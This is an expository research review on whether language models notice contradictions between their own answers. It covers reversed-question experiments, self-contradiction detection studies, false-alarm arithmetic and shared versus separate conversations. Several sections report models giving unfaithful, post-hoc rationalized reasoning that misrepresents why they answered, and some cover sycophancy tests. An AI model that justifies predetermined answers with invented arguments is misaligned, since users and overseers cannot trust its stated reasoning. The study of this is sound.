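# Whether language models notice their own contradictions when both answers are shown together

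## How a model comes to defend two opposite answers, and what noticing would require

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text before it. The same model can give incompatible answers to closely related questions in different chats, with a plausible argument for each. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) documents many such cases. In one, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from April 2025, whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered No, explaining that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot be south of a place in the Southern Hemisphere. In a fresh chat, they asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. It is about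 47 degrees of latitude farther south, but the model answered No again, this time arguing that the two places are on different continents and too far apart for "south of" to mean anything.

The researchers repeated each question 200 times. The model answered No 198 times to the first wording and 126 times to the reversed one, so a random pair of chats, one with each wording, has about a 62% chance of containing two Noes. Most research on reversed questions examines why such conflicts happen, rather than whether the model would notice them if it could read both answers together.

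### Why one chat does not constrain another

A model's context is the text it can read while it produces its next words. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares it to a working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training. The page explains that at each turn the model receives the whole conversation so far plus the new message, and that its reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. Nothing else carries over between turns. Anthropic calls conversations through its programming interface "stateless", meaning that developers must resend any earlier exchange they want the model to have.

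Two chats with the same model share its weights, the numbers set by training, but neither chat contains a record of the other. The answers will still agree on a fact the model learned well, such as the year of a famous film, but they can differ on one it learned only vaguely.

Experimenters can therefore use separate contexts or a shared one. With separate contexts, they ask each question in a fresh chat, so the model can't see either answer while writing the other. With a shared context, the model can read both answers, or it can read its first answer while it works on the second question. These two versions of the shared design test different things, because a model that can see its first answer may write a second one that agrees with it, leaving no contradiction to notice.

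A shared context can also be less complete than it looks. In 2025 Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* stated that the company's interface removed a model's earlier thinking from later turns. A reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought (step-by-step working) before it answers, could then read its old answer without the working that led to it.

### The reversed-question study

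Arcuschin and colleagues built their questions from 29 sets of facts about subjects such as films, books, historical figures, cities and newspaper articles. They compared two entities from a set in both directions, asking, for example, whether X is longer than Y and whether Y is longer than X. To make the questions hard, they kept to fairly obscure entities. They also required at least two web sources for each value and a minimum gap between the two values. They then used ChatGPT-4o to remove questions it judged ambiguous, along with pairs for which answering Yes to both or No to both would be consistent. That left 4,834 pairs. They put each question ten times to each of 15 frontier models from six developers and, as a baseline, to the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a Yes or a No.

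The researchers counted a question pair as "unfaithful", their word for stated reasoning that does not match the process behind the answer, if it met three criteria:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. This amounts to the same word in at least 15 of the 20 responses.
- The whole group of questions on that property and comparison, for instance all the questions about which of two books is shorter, leaned at least 5% away from an even split of Yes and No.
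- The question that drew more wrong answers was one whose correct answer ran against that lean.

The second and third criteria separate a systematic tilt from scattered mistakes. The rates varied enormously between models:

| Model | Released | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 6.54% |
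| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained | July 2024 | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | February 2025 | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000-token thinking budget | February 2025 | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024-token thinking budget | February 2025 | 0.04% |

The figures in the table measure a stable lean, not the overall chance that two chats will contradict each other. Suppose a model always answers Yes or No, and is correct with probability *p* on a question and *q* on its reversal. Two fresh chats, one for each question, then contradict each other with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). This is at least one half for a pair that meets the criteria. A pair with 90% accuracy in both directions never meets the criteria, but it still produces a contradiction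 in 18% of draws.

The lowest rates also need careful reading. The 0.04% is two pairs. With the small thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to give a clear answer in at least one of its ten responses on 27.1% of the questions, against 6.5% with the large budget, so abstention probably explains part of the low rate. Ambiguity is a bigger problem, because one of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged that 2.0% of the pairs that survive the filter are still ambiguous (95% interval 0.9% to 4.3%). That could in principle account for all of DeepSeek R1's 0.37%, though not for GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%. The researchers also reran the flagged pairs of the eight models with the lowest rates, with 100 responses per question, and on average about 76% of those pairs stayed flagged. This makes sampling luck an unlikely explanation for most of them, but an ambiguous question can also produce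 a stable pattern.

All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, but later models still contradict themselves on other tests. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI models on logically related rewordings of the same questions. GPT-5.4 reached 98.9% accuracy on the base questions but was consistent across only 86.6% of the question families. GPT-5.4-mini had the same base accuracy but 60.3% consistency, which rose to 85.4% with reasoning switched on. The older reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9% consistency. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) paired questions with their negations, and the first-token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B favoured No for both in 196 of 480 pairs. A single inconsistent answer can make a whole family of rewordings count as inconsistent, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those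 in the table.

### Changed facts and switched arguments

Much of what the researchers found in the responses fits two patterns. In one, the model changes a fact between answers. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, it gave Jordan's book more than 800 pages in seven of ten responses. When they asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it gave Jordan's book about 600 pages in all ten. It put *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages in both cases, so it could answer Yes to both questions.

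In the other pattern, the model may keep the same facts but change its argument, as with the Ajay River. Gemini 1.5 Pro did something similar with two Californian ZIP codes. When it relied on their numerical order, it stated that ZIP codes rise from west to east for one wording of the question and from east to west for the reversed wording, and answered Yes to both. A cruder failure, which the researchers call answer flipping, occurs when the model's reasoning reaches the correct comparison but the model then gives the wrong answer.

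Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the two main patterns as post-hoc rationalization, in which the model argues for an answer that something other than the argument has already settled. Here, that would be a lean towards Yes or No that comes with the form of the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) had already defined post-hoc reasoning as reasoning produced after the conclusion is established, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls the settled conclusion a "pre-committed answer".

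They also set out a serious rival explanation. Different wording may cause a model to retrieve different facts, and the model may then reason from them faithfully. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of pairs showed changed facts and no switched argument. A median of 45% showed a switched argument, with or without changed facts. The researchers reply that retrieval cannot explain the median of 18% that showed a switched argument with no change of facts, but I would not rely heavily on that figure.

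A language model assigned these labels, and its agreement with human annotators on switched arguments was only a little better than chance (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the individual cases are more persuasive than the percentage.

In one of those cases, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, answered Yes in 25 of 25 chats when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and Yes in 23 of 25 chats when asked the reverse. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999, but when asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, it gave years from 1987 to 2013. If its guesses had not depended on the question, they would have fallen on both sides of 1999 for both versions, but they nearly always fell on the side that made the answer Yes. The retrieval explanation could still account for this if the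 words "released later than *Taal*" themselves prompt a later date. The researchers also probed a model's internal activations and detected part of the lean before the reasoning began, which favours rationalization but doesn't settle the matter.

### What counts as a contradictory pair

Two answers from the same model form a contradictory pair if no possible state of the world would make both true under the same reading of the questions. A reading fixes what the names refer to, the time in question and the standard of comparison. One can tell that a pair is contradictory without knowing which answer is false.

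Answering No to both "Is X older than Y?" and "Is Y older than X?" is a contradiction only if X and Y differ in age. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore kept a gap between the values being compared and had their judge mark any No based on a tie.

Contradictions are harder to identify when the question is ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the large thinking budget mostly answered Yes when asked if the city of Mérida has a smaller area than Pavlohrad, and mostly Yes to the reverse. But published figures for Mérida's area include 27 and 59 square kilometres. If one answer refers to the narrower city boundary and the other to the wider one, they don't contradict each other and may both be true. If neither answer names a boundary, the text alone doesn't show whether they contradict each other, and an experimenter does best to drop the question.

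The two answers about the Ajay River count as contradictory even though the second uses a different standard. It treats places on different continents as having no north–south relation, so neither place is south of the other and both Noes come out true. But under the definition, the reading is set by the questions, and an answer can't change it. The two questions are the same sentence with the names swapped, and its ordinary reading is a comparison of latitudes.

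That verdict is open to dispute. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two claims in a single response as a contradiction only if they use the same conditions, time and measurement convention, and the model has withdrawn neither. Under this rule, the Ajay pair might not count as a contradiction. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to address this objection with 2,650 new pairs of places, matched on longitude for questions about latitude and on latitude for questions about longitude. GPT-4o-mini was still unfaithful on 9.06% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 4.72%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no unfaithful pairs.

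Finally, two answers can both be false and still be compatible. Suppose a model says that the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and that the Salar is not south of the river. Both statements are wrong, but they don't contradict each other. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that either answer is right, although a contradiction does guarantee that at least one is wrong. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of linked questions about distances and viewpoints, accordingly reports that its models never broke a consistency constraint when all the answers involved were correct.

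### Four abilities that "noticing" runs together

Detection means saying that two answers conflict, whether or not anyone asked. Repair means replacing a contradictory pair with consistent answers, which may still be false. Together they involve four abilities, and a model could have some without the others.

To recognize that the two texts in the Ajay pair conflict, a model must know that two places cannot each be south of the other and that their latitudes differ. A model that recognizes the conflict may still not report it. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received two incompatible persona instructions. They acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether both could be satisfied, but in only 22% while carrying out an ordinary task. These conflicts were between instructions, not between the models' own answers, but the gap is a reason not to infer from a model's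 silence that it cannot detect a conflict.

**Recognising both answers as its own.** In a shared chat, the formatting already marks who wrote what. Without those marks, the evidence that models can recognise their own text is mixed, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings the same way. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they had written given passages. Always answering no would have scored 90%, but the models averaged 82.1% on 100-word passages and 72.3% on 500-word ones. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the spread of a model's next-token predictions as it reads. In five instruction-tuned models, the predictions were more concentrated when the model read its own text than when it read text by any of the others. A model's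 processing can therefore reflect authorship even where its answer to a direct question does not.

**Working out which answer is wrong** does require knowledge of the world. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could in principle detect that it had dated *Puratchikkaaran* both before and after 1999 and still be unable to tell which answer was right. Even knowledge may not be enough. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes models that write a correct proof and then reject it when asked separately to check it.

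A model can admit an error without changing its conclusion. It can also change its answer because a user objected, without having noticed any contradiction. An experimenter who records only the final answers can't distinguish this from a model correcting a contradiction it had noticed.

### Two opposed expectations

There is a good argument that detection should be easy, because comparing two answers demands much less than producing them did. A reader who has never heard of *The Great Hunt* can see that it does not have both 800 pages and 600, and a reader who cannot place the Ajay River can see that two opposite comparisons cannot both be false unless there is a tie. The obscurity that produced the contradictions no longer matters once both answers are shown. The argument is strongest for changed facts, where the conflicting numbers appear in the text. It is weaker for switched arguments,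 where the model has to see that it used two reasonable-looking standards to answer what is really one question.

The opposing argument is that models continue a text, and a continuation usually agrees with what came before. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that a model's first output in a session anchors whatever follows, so a review in the same session is biased towards confirmation from the start. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark on revising conclusions after new evidence, offers a hint of this. Having already kept to a Yes made it harder for one model to label the later evidence as weakening.

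The most direct measurement complicates the picture. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, took 22 open-weight models, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, and inserted a Yes or a No as the model's own reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport. He then asked a different question about the same thing and measured how far the inserted word moved the answer. Write $L_Y$ for the log-odds of Yes on the second question when the inserted word was Yes, and $L_N$ for the same log-odds when it was No. The effect, which Armstrong calls the coupling, is the difference between them:

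$$\kappa = L_Y - L_N.$$

A positive value means the second answer moves towards the same word as the first. In all but one model, the inserted word shifted the probability of Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. But in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, the second answer moved towards the opposite word in most pairs. In one of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt raised the share of positive pairs from 12% to 81%.

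An earlier answer does influence a later one, but "the model sticks to what it wrote" is too simple a description of that influence. The sign of the effect also doesn't measure consistency. Someone who says that chess is a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby, and when the second question reverses the first, consistency requires the opposite word. A model that merely tended to repeat its last word would contradict itself more often on such questions in a shared context than in separate ones. Armstrong also inserted the first answers himself and used one-word replies, which leaves out the paragraph of supporting argument that a model might go on to defend.

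Arcuschin and colleagues show that contradictory pairs occur and that some models produce them systematically. Their study does not settle which of the two expectations is right, because they asked every question in a separate chat. (They did have models judge faulty steps in the models' own proofs, but only one solution at a time.) Gemini 2.5 Flash's two "No" answers about the Ajay River never appeared in the same context, so the study leaves open whether the model would have objected to them.

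## Experiments that show a model two statements and ask whether they conflict

### The missing direct test

Showing Gemini 2.5 Flash both of its answers about the Ajay River in one chat, and asking whether they conflict, would test whether it detects the contradiction. A proper experiment would collect contradictory pairs of answers that a model gave in separate contexts, keep the argument that came with each answer, and show both to the same model. It would also include compatible pairs to count false alarms, where the model reports a contradiction that doesn't exist.

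We know of no published experiment with this design, though one may exist. Arcuschin and colleagues had suitable data, including more than 600 question pairs from GPT-4o-mini that met their criteria, but they did not use it this way.

The nearest substitutes each leave something out. Two studies from 2023 had models judge statements that they had written themselves, but the statements were short and came without supporting arguments. Later studies used newer models, but in those the experimenters wrote the contradictions. (Asking a model to pick the best of several conflicting solutions is a different task, since the model can pick one without ever saying that they conflict.)

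### Two sentences for the same slot

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, came closest. They tested GPT-4, ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo), Llama 2 70B Chat and Vicuna-13B, all of them now history. They began by asking a model to describe a person or thing, which produced a text of roughly seven to twelve sentences. They then used each sentence to obtain a possible rival:

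1. A small extraction program reduced the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "He", "was born" and a date.
2. The researchers deleted the object. They gave the model the text that came before the sentence, along with the subject and the relation, and asked it to write the next sentence and fill the gap.
3. The new sentence and the original one formed a pair.

The gap makes both sentences address the same point, and the model cannot see the original while it writes the second. A model asked to rephrase the original sentence would have little room to disagree with it, and one asked only to continue the text could change the subject. The researchers describe the two sentences as generated "within the same context", meaning that the same opening text precedes both.

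ChatGPT wrote in one sentence that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, and in a second sentence that he was born in 1960. Freeman was born in 1957, so both sentences are wrong. Human annotators found that both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs.

The procedure produced at least one contradiction for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, 15.7% of GPT-4's, 19.0% of Llama 2's and 22.9% of Vicuna's. Because the procedure deliberately probed for contradictions, these rates do not measure how often a sentence in an ordinary ChatGPT text contradicts another part of it.

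To test detection, Mündler and colleagues gave a model the opening text and the two statements. They asked it to explain whether the statements contradicted each other, then conclude with Yes or No. Two annotators independently labelled each pair, and the model's answers were scored against those labels. When ChatGPT judged pairs of its own statements, it caught 83.2% of the contradictions (recall), and 84.2% of the contradictions it reported were real (precision).

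ChatGPT did no worse on its own sentences than on those of other models. On the other models' pairs, its recall ranged from 79.7% to 89.0% and its precision from 72.9% to 80.1%. This is only mild evidence against the idea that a model judges its own work more leniently, because the pairs from different models may have differed in difficulty. The prompt also presented the sentences as two statements about Freeman without saying who wrote them, so the test could not detect leniency that depends on knowing that.

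The choice of judge mattered much more than the choice of author:

| Judge of ChatGPT's sentence pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 95.3% | 45.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 90.0% | 25.1% |

Vicuna missed three out of four contradictions, even though it was shown both sentences and asked directly whether they conflicted. The argument that comparing two answers is easy, however hard they were to produce, therefore fails for this small 2023 model. When the weaker judges did report a contradiction, they were nearly always right.

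The researchers also asked ChatGPT to repair the pairs by removing the conflicting information. It cut Freeman's birth date and kept the statement that he was born in the United States. The procedure ran for three rounds and then deleted any sentence the judge still flagged, which removed 89.5% of ChatGPT's contradictions. This repair doesn't require knowing which sentence is true, which is an advantage when both are often false. It is less useful for a question like the one about the Ajay River, where the user wants a yes or no and deleting the disputed claim leaves no answer.

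### A number sequence and its rule

*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) used a task in which the judge has to calculate before it can see a conflict, unlike with two different birth years for the same person. The main models were text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

The researchers gave a model the start of a number sequence that more than one rule could have produced. For example, the sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4*x* + 3, but another rule in their set produces the same three numbers and then 15 again. They asked for the next number in one prompt and for the rule, written as a line of Python code, in a separate prompt. Each prompt listed the possible rules and gave eight worked examples. Neither 19 nor 15 is a mistake, but a model that continues with 15 and then names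 4*x* + 3 as the rule has contradicted itself.

A program can check whether the two answers agree by running the rule. They agreed in 67% of cases for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers estimate that agreement would have been 9% to 15% if the models had chosen at random among the valid answers. So a model tends to settle on the same reading of an ambiguous sequence even in separate contexts.

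Bartsch and colleagues then gave each model the rule and the next number it had produced, and asked whether the two were consistent. The weaker models tended to call inconsistent answers consistent. GPT-4 made the opposite error, calling consistent answers inconsistent, so its judgments greatly understated its consistency.

A model that labels more of its pairs consistent than actually are must have missed some contradictions, and one that labels fewer must have raised some false alarms. GPT-4, although the most consistent of the three, therefore reported some contradictions in its own answers that did not exist.

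The comparison is less informative about individual pairs. Suppose that a model is consistent on 82% of its pairs and calls a random 82% of them consistent. Its overall estimate is exactly right and about 70% of its verdicts are correct (0.82² + 0.18²), yet it cannot tell a contradictory pair from a consistent one. A matching total would therefore be weak evidence that a model can judge individual pairs, but the mismatch that Bartsch and colleagues found does show that the verdicts were unreliable, at least on a task where checking takes arithmetic. GPT-4 named the correct rule for only 59% of unambiguous sequences, so it had limited skill to apply to the check.

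### Contradictions that experimenters wrote

If the experimenter writes the contradiction, there is no dispute about whether the two statements conflict, and the experimenter can test every model on the same items, but the models are no longer judging their own answers.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) included a short test of this kind in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They described a fictional map through a series of contradictory relations, each giving one object's distance east or west and north or south of the next. The prompt told the model to infer the direction from one object to another, or to answer "INCONSISTENT" if it detected contradictory information.

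The researchers used 380 samples. Their fictional map has 20 objects, which form 380 ordered pairs, so the samples may all be questions about one contradictory map rather than 380 different contradictions.

The scores ranged from 9% for Llama 3 8B to 99% for o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 15%, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 58%. Lin and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can flag contradictions and that models such as GPT-4o are very weak at it.

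Their other results suggest a less flattering explanation for part of the gap. They also gave the models maps of the same form with no contradiction in them and counted wrong answers:

| Model | Wrong on consistent maps (east–west / north–south) | Contradictions reported |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0% / 3% | 99% |
| o1-mini | 6% / 6% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27% / 26% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 55% / 57% | 41% |
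| DeepSeek V3 | 81% / 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 80% / 73% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 74% / 84% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 73% / 72% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V2 16B | 83% / 75% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% / 77% | 9% |

The models that could follow a long chain of positions reported the contradiction, and most of those that couldn't did not. A model that loses track of the positions after a few steps cannot detect that the chain doesn't close. GPT-4o's 15% may therefore reflect difficulty tracking positions more than an inability to recognize contradictions. However, several error rates are well above 50%, which is worse than guessing between east and west, so some models may have read the directions backwards. Difficulty tracking positions also doesn't explain why detection varied from 9% to 38% among the models that were wrong about three times in four.

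Lin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, which is the bigger gap in the design. A model that answered "INCONSISTENT" to every pair would have scored 100%.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) tests sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, including versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss. A typical item gives five rules, from "if A then B" to "if E then F", states that A is true, and asks whether F is true. It also includes a premise that C is false, although A and the first two rules imply that C is true. The researchers put this conflict in the middle of the chain so that a model could not find it by matching words against the question, and they replaced the letters with random strings. Models could answer True, False or Indeterminate, and only Indeterminate counted as correct.

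All seven instruction-tuned models (ordinary chat models without special training in long reasoning) could follow the chain. They answered correctly every time the premises were consistent, even at 128 steps. When the premises conflicted, six of the seven never answered Indeterminate, and the seventh, Mistral Small 3.2, did so once in 320 trials. The nine reasoning models gave that answer in 7.5% to 72.5% of trials, depending on the model.

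The clean chains also check for false alarms, because their correct answer was always True. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, for example, made no errors in its completed trials on clean chains or on chains padded with irrelevant rules, and it answered Indeterminate in 72.5% of the contradictory cases. These results show that it distinguished contradictory chains from consistent ones, which no score in the fictional-map test can establish.

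The zeros are harder to interpret. The prompt limited the model to the rules and three possible answers, but didn't include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflict. That word would naturally mean that the rules don't provide enough information, which isn't the problem when they contradict each other. Classical logic doesn't settle the answer either, because anything follows from contradictory premises, including F. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both points. A model that answered True may have missed the conflict, or it may have noticed it and judged that the chain still led to F.

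### What an invitation to report does to the comparison

The prompt in the fictional-map test names inconsistency as a possible answer, and the logic-chain prompt does not. The two benchmarks can't show whether naming it raises scores, because the maps were much harder. Two distilled versions of DeepSeek R1 took both tests and scored 31% and 41% on the maps, against 72.5% and 62.5% on the logic chains. Naming inconsistency might still help, by analogy with *Silent Arbitration*, where models acknowledged conflicting instructions far more often when someone asked about them.

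Reasoning models do better whether or not the instructions invite them to report an inconsistency, so the invitation alone does not create their advantage. It does affect what the advantage consists of. On the maps, the instructions allowed every model to report an inconsistency, so the gap probably comes mostly from the ability to trace the relations and partly from a greater readiness to report one. On the logic chains, nearly every model could trace the relations, so the gap reflects either noticing the conflict or deciding, without being told, that a conflict is a reason to withhold an answer.

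Output length is a second confound in the logic-chain comparison. Islam and colleagues limited the instruction-tuned models to 128 tokens of output and allowed the reasoning models between 6,144 and 8,192. The higher limit may account for some of the difference that they attribute to training. It can't account for all of it, because Gemma 4 12B, run as a reasoning model with 6,144 tokens, still reached only 7.5%, against zero for the instruction-tuned version.

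The position of the conflicting premise also affected the results, but not consistently. The version of DeepSeek R1 distilled into Llama 8B answered Indeterminate in 90% of trials when the conflict came last and in 55% when it came first. DeepSeek R1 14B and the larger run of Phi-4 Reasoning Plus did better when the conflict came first. With 20 trials in each position, most of these differences are uncertain, but an experimenter who returns two answers to a model should vary their order.

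Separating these influences would require running the same items with and without the invitation and giving every model the same output limit. Neither study did this. They also didn't test the leading closed models of 2026, so the best evidence on current models comes from fairly small models.

### False alarms on consistent statements

A high detection rate means little if the model also reports contradictions where there are none. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) used logic puzzles to measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate of four open models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 11B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-VL 8B.

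The puzzles consist of statements about one another's truth. Suppose A states that B is true, B states that C is false, and C states that A is false and B is true. This puzzle has exactly one solution, although it looks like a paradox because the statements refer to one another in a circle. A and B must have the same truth value. C requires them to differ, so C is false, which makes B true and therefore A true. The prompt asked whether a given statement was TRUE, FALSE, UNDERDETERMINED or INCONSISTENT, and defined INCONSISTENT as meaning that no assignment of truth values satisfies all the conditions.

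On circular puzzles that had a solution, the models wrongly answered INCONSISTENT 43% of the time. Bae also made a version of each puzzle that replaced the references closing the circle with constants and left almost all the wording unchanged. On these versions, the models wrongly answered INCONSISTENT 16% of the time. On circular puzzles that had no solution, they answered INCONSISTENT 64% of the time. If Bae had tested only the puzzles with no solution, as Lin and colleagues did with their maps, 64% would have looked like a fair ability to detect contradictions. Compared with the 43% false-alarm rate, it looks more like a tendency to call tangled statements contradictory.

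The rate of false alarms on solvable circular puzzles varied widely between models, at 60% for Gemma 2 9B and 9% for Qwen3-VL 8B. When Bae restated the puzzles as lists of logical constraints that didn't mention truth, false alarms fell sharply, but correct reports of contradictions also fell, from 64% to 16%. The rewording made the models less likely to report contradictions without making them better at recognising them.

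Two answers about a river and a salt flat don't refer to each other's truth, so the 43% figure doesn't predict how models would handle ordinary contradictory pairs. The closest match in the study is a small set of ordinary constraint problems with no circularity. The false-alarm rate on those was 7%, but that is only 7 of 96 answers, and six of the seven came from Llama 3.2 11B. On the unsolvable problems in that set, the models answered INCONSISTENT in 3 of 32 cases (9%), barely more often than on the solvable ones. All three correct reports came from Qwen3-VL 8B.

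### Why most reports of a rare contradiction can be wrong

False alarms matter most when contradictions are rare. Take a model that produces 37 contradictory pairs in every 10,000, and a judge that catches 90% of contradictions and raises a false alarm on 5% of compatible pairs:

| | Judge reports a conflict | Judge reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs | 33 | 4 | 37 |
| Compatible pairs | 498 | 9,465 | 9,963 |
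| Total | 531 | 9,469 | 10,000 |

Only 33 of the 531 reports are correct, or about 6%. In general, if a share *b* of the pairs are contradictory, and the judge has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of its reports that are correct is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The figure of 37 in 10,000 is DeepSeek R1's rate on the reversed questions, a rate that counts only stable leans. With GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%, about 74% of the same judge's reports would be right. So a judge can look trustworthy on the output of an inconsistent model and be nearly useless on that of a more consistent one, even though its ability hasn't changed.

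The same arithmetic applies to ChatGPT's precision of 84.2% on its own sentence pairs. If about 17.7% of those pairs were contradictory, its precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 3%. If only 37 in 10,000 pairs were contradictory, a judge with the same recall and false-alarm rate would be right in about 8% of its reports. In that setting, a judge that catches 90% of contradictions would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 300 for half of its reports to be right.

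A model's errors in spotting contradictions matter most for free text, where a person or model has to read both answers to find a conflict. If a reversed question gets bare Yes or No answers, a few lines of code can find the contradiction by checking whether the two answers are the same. A second reading of the flagged pairs would help if its errors were independent of those in the first. At the same error rates, it would leave about 30 true reports and 25 false ones. But a model that misreads a pair once is likely to misread it the same way again.

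Arcuschin and colleagues had models search for illogical steps in their own solutions to competition mathematics problems, each in a new chat. DeepSeek R1 flagged 36 of its 172 correct solutions, including both of those with a fault that the researchers had confirmed by hand. About 6% of its reports were therefore confirmed, much as in the worked example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, flagged 53 of 69, including all 13 with a confirmed fault. The researchers had confirmed faults only in solutions that an earlier automatic screening picked out, so some of the remaining reports may have been right.

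## Experiments that compare one shared conversation with separate ones

In the tests above, the model judged two finished statements. A model that can read its first answer while writing the second may avoid the contradiction. To measure this, researchers ask the same questions both in one conversation and in separate ones, then compare how well the answers agree.

The questions should have the same wording and order in both conditions. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), which interviewed chatbots, some of them in the role of therapy clients, met this requirement. In half of its 200 sessions the model could read the whole transcript so far, and in the other half each question started a new conversation.

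Removing the earlier turns can also remove information a question needs. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to the last message of a conversation with answers to the same message alone, and found that 44.7% differed materially. The answers written with the full conversation scored higher for satisfaction (3.80 against 3.31 out of 4). A changed answer is therefore not necessarily inconsistent, and the design works best with questions that make complete sense alone, as reversed questions do.

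### Stated intentions and later behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether a model's reports about itself predict its behaviour. They used 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and four tasks:

- a card game that measures risk-taking;
- a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's views, modelled on Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure;
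- a test of honesty, based on how well the model's stated confidence was calibrated;
- a sorting test for implicit bias.

Each model also filled in a questionnaire about the specific behaviour, for example rating whether it intended to turn over cards carefully. No prompt told the model to act as it had said it would. In the same-session version, the questionnaire and the model's replies stayed in the context during the task. In the separate-session version, the task began in a new chat.

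The researchers ran about 54 settings per model, varying the temperature (how random the sampling is), the seed, the system prompt and the version of the questionnaire. Within each model they calculated the correlation *r* between self-report and behaviour. The effect of sharing a session is then

$$\Delta r = r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{separate}}.$$

| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Difference (95% interval) |
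|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.25) |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.07 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.47 means that the questionnaire accounts for about 22% of the variation in sycophantic behaviour (0.47²). With separate sessions, it accounts for almost none. Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation when the sessions were separate. Claude 4.5 Haiku's fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen 235B's fell the most, from 0.72 to −0.14.

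For sycophancy, the models' behaviour changed between the two versions. Their self-reports correlated at 0.59, but their behaviour correlated at −0.02. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it.

But the shared session contains both the questions, which describe a way to behave, and the model's answers, so the correlation could come from either. A third condition that kept the questionnaire in the context but deleted the model's replies would show how much each contributes.

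On the bias task, a model gave more stereotyped answers in the settings where it reported a stronger intention to sort without bias. This held about equally whether or not the model could read its report.

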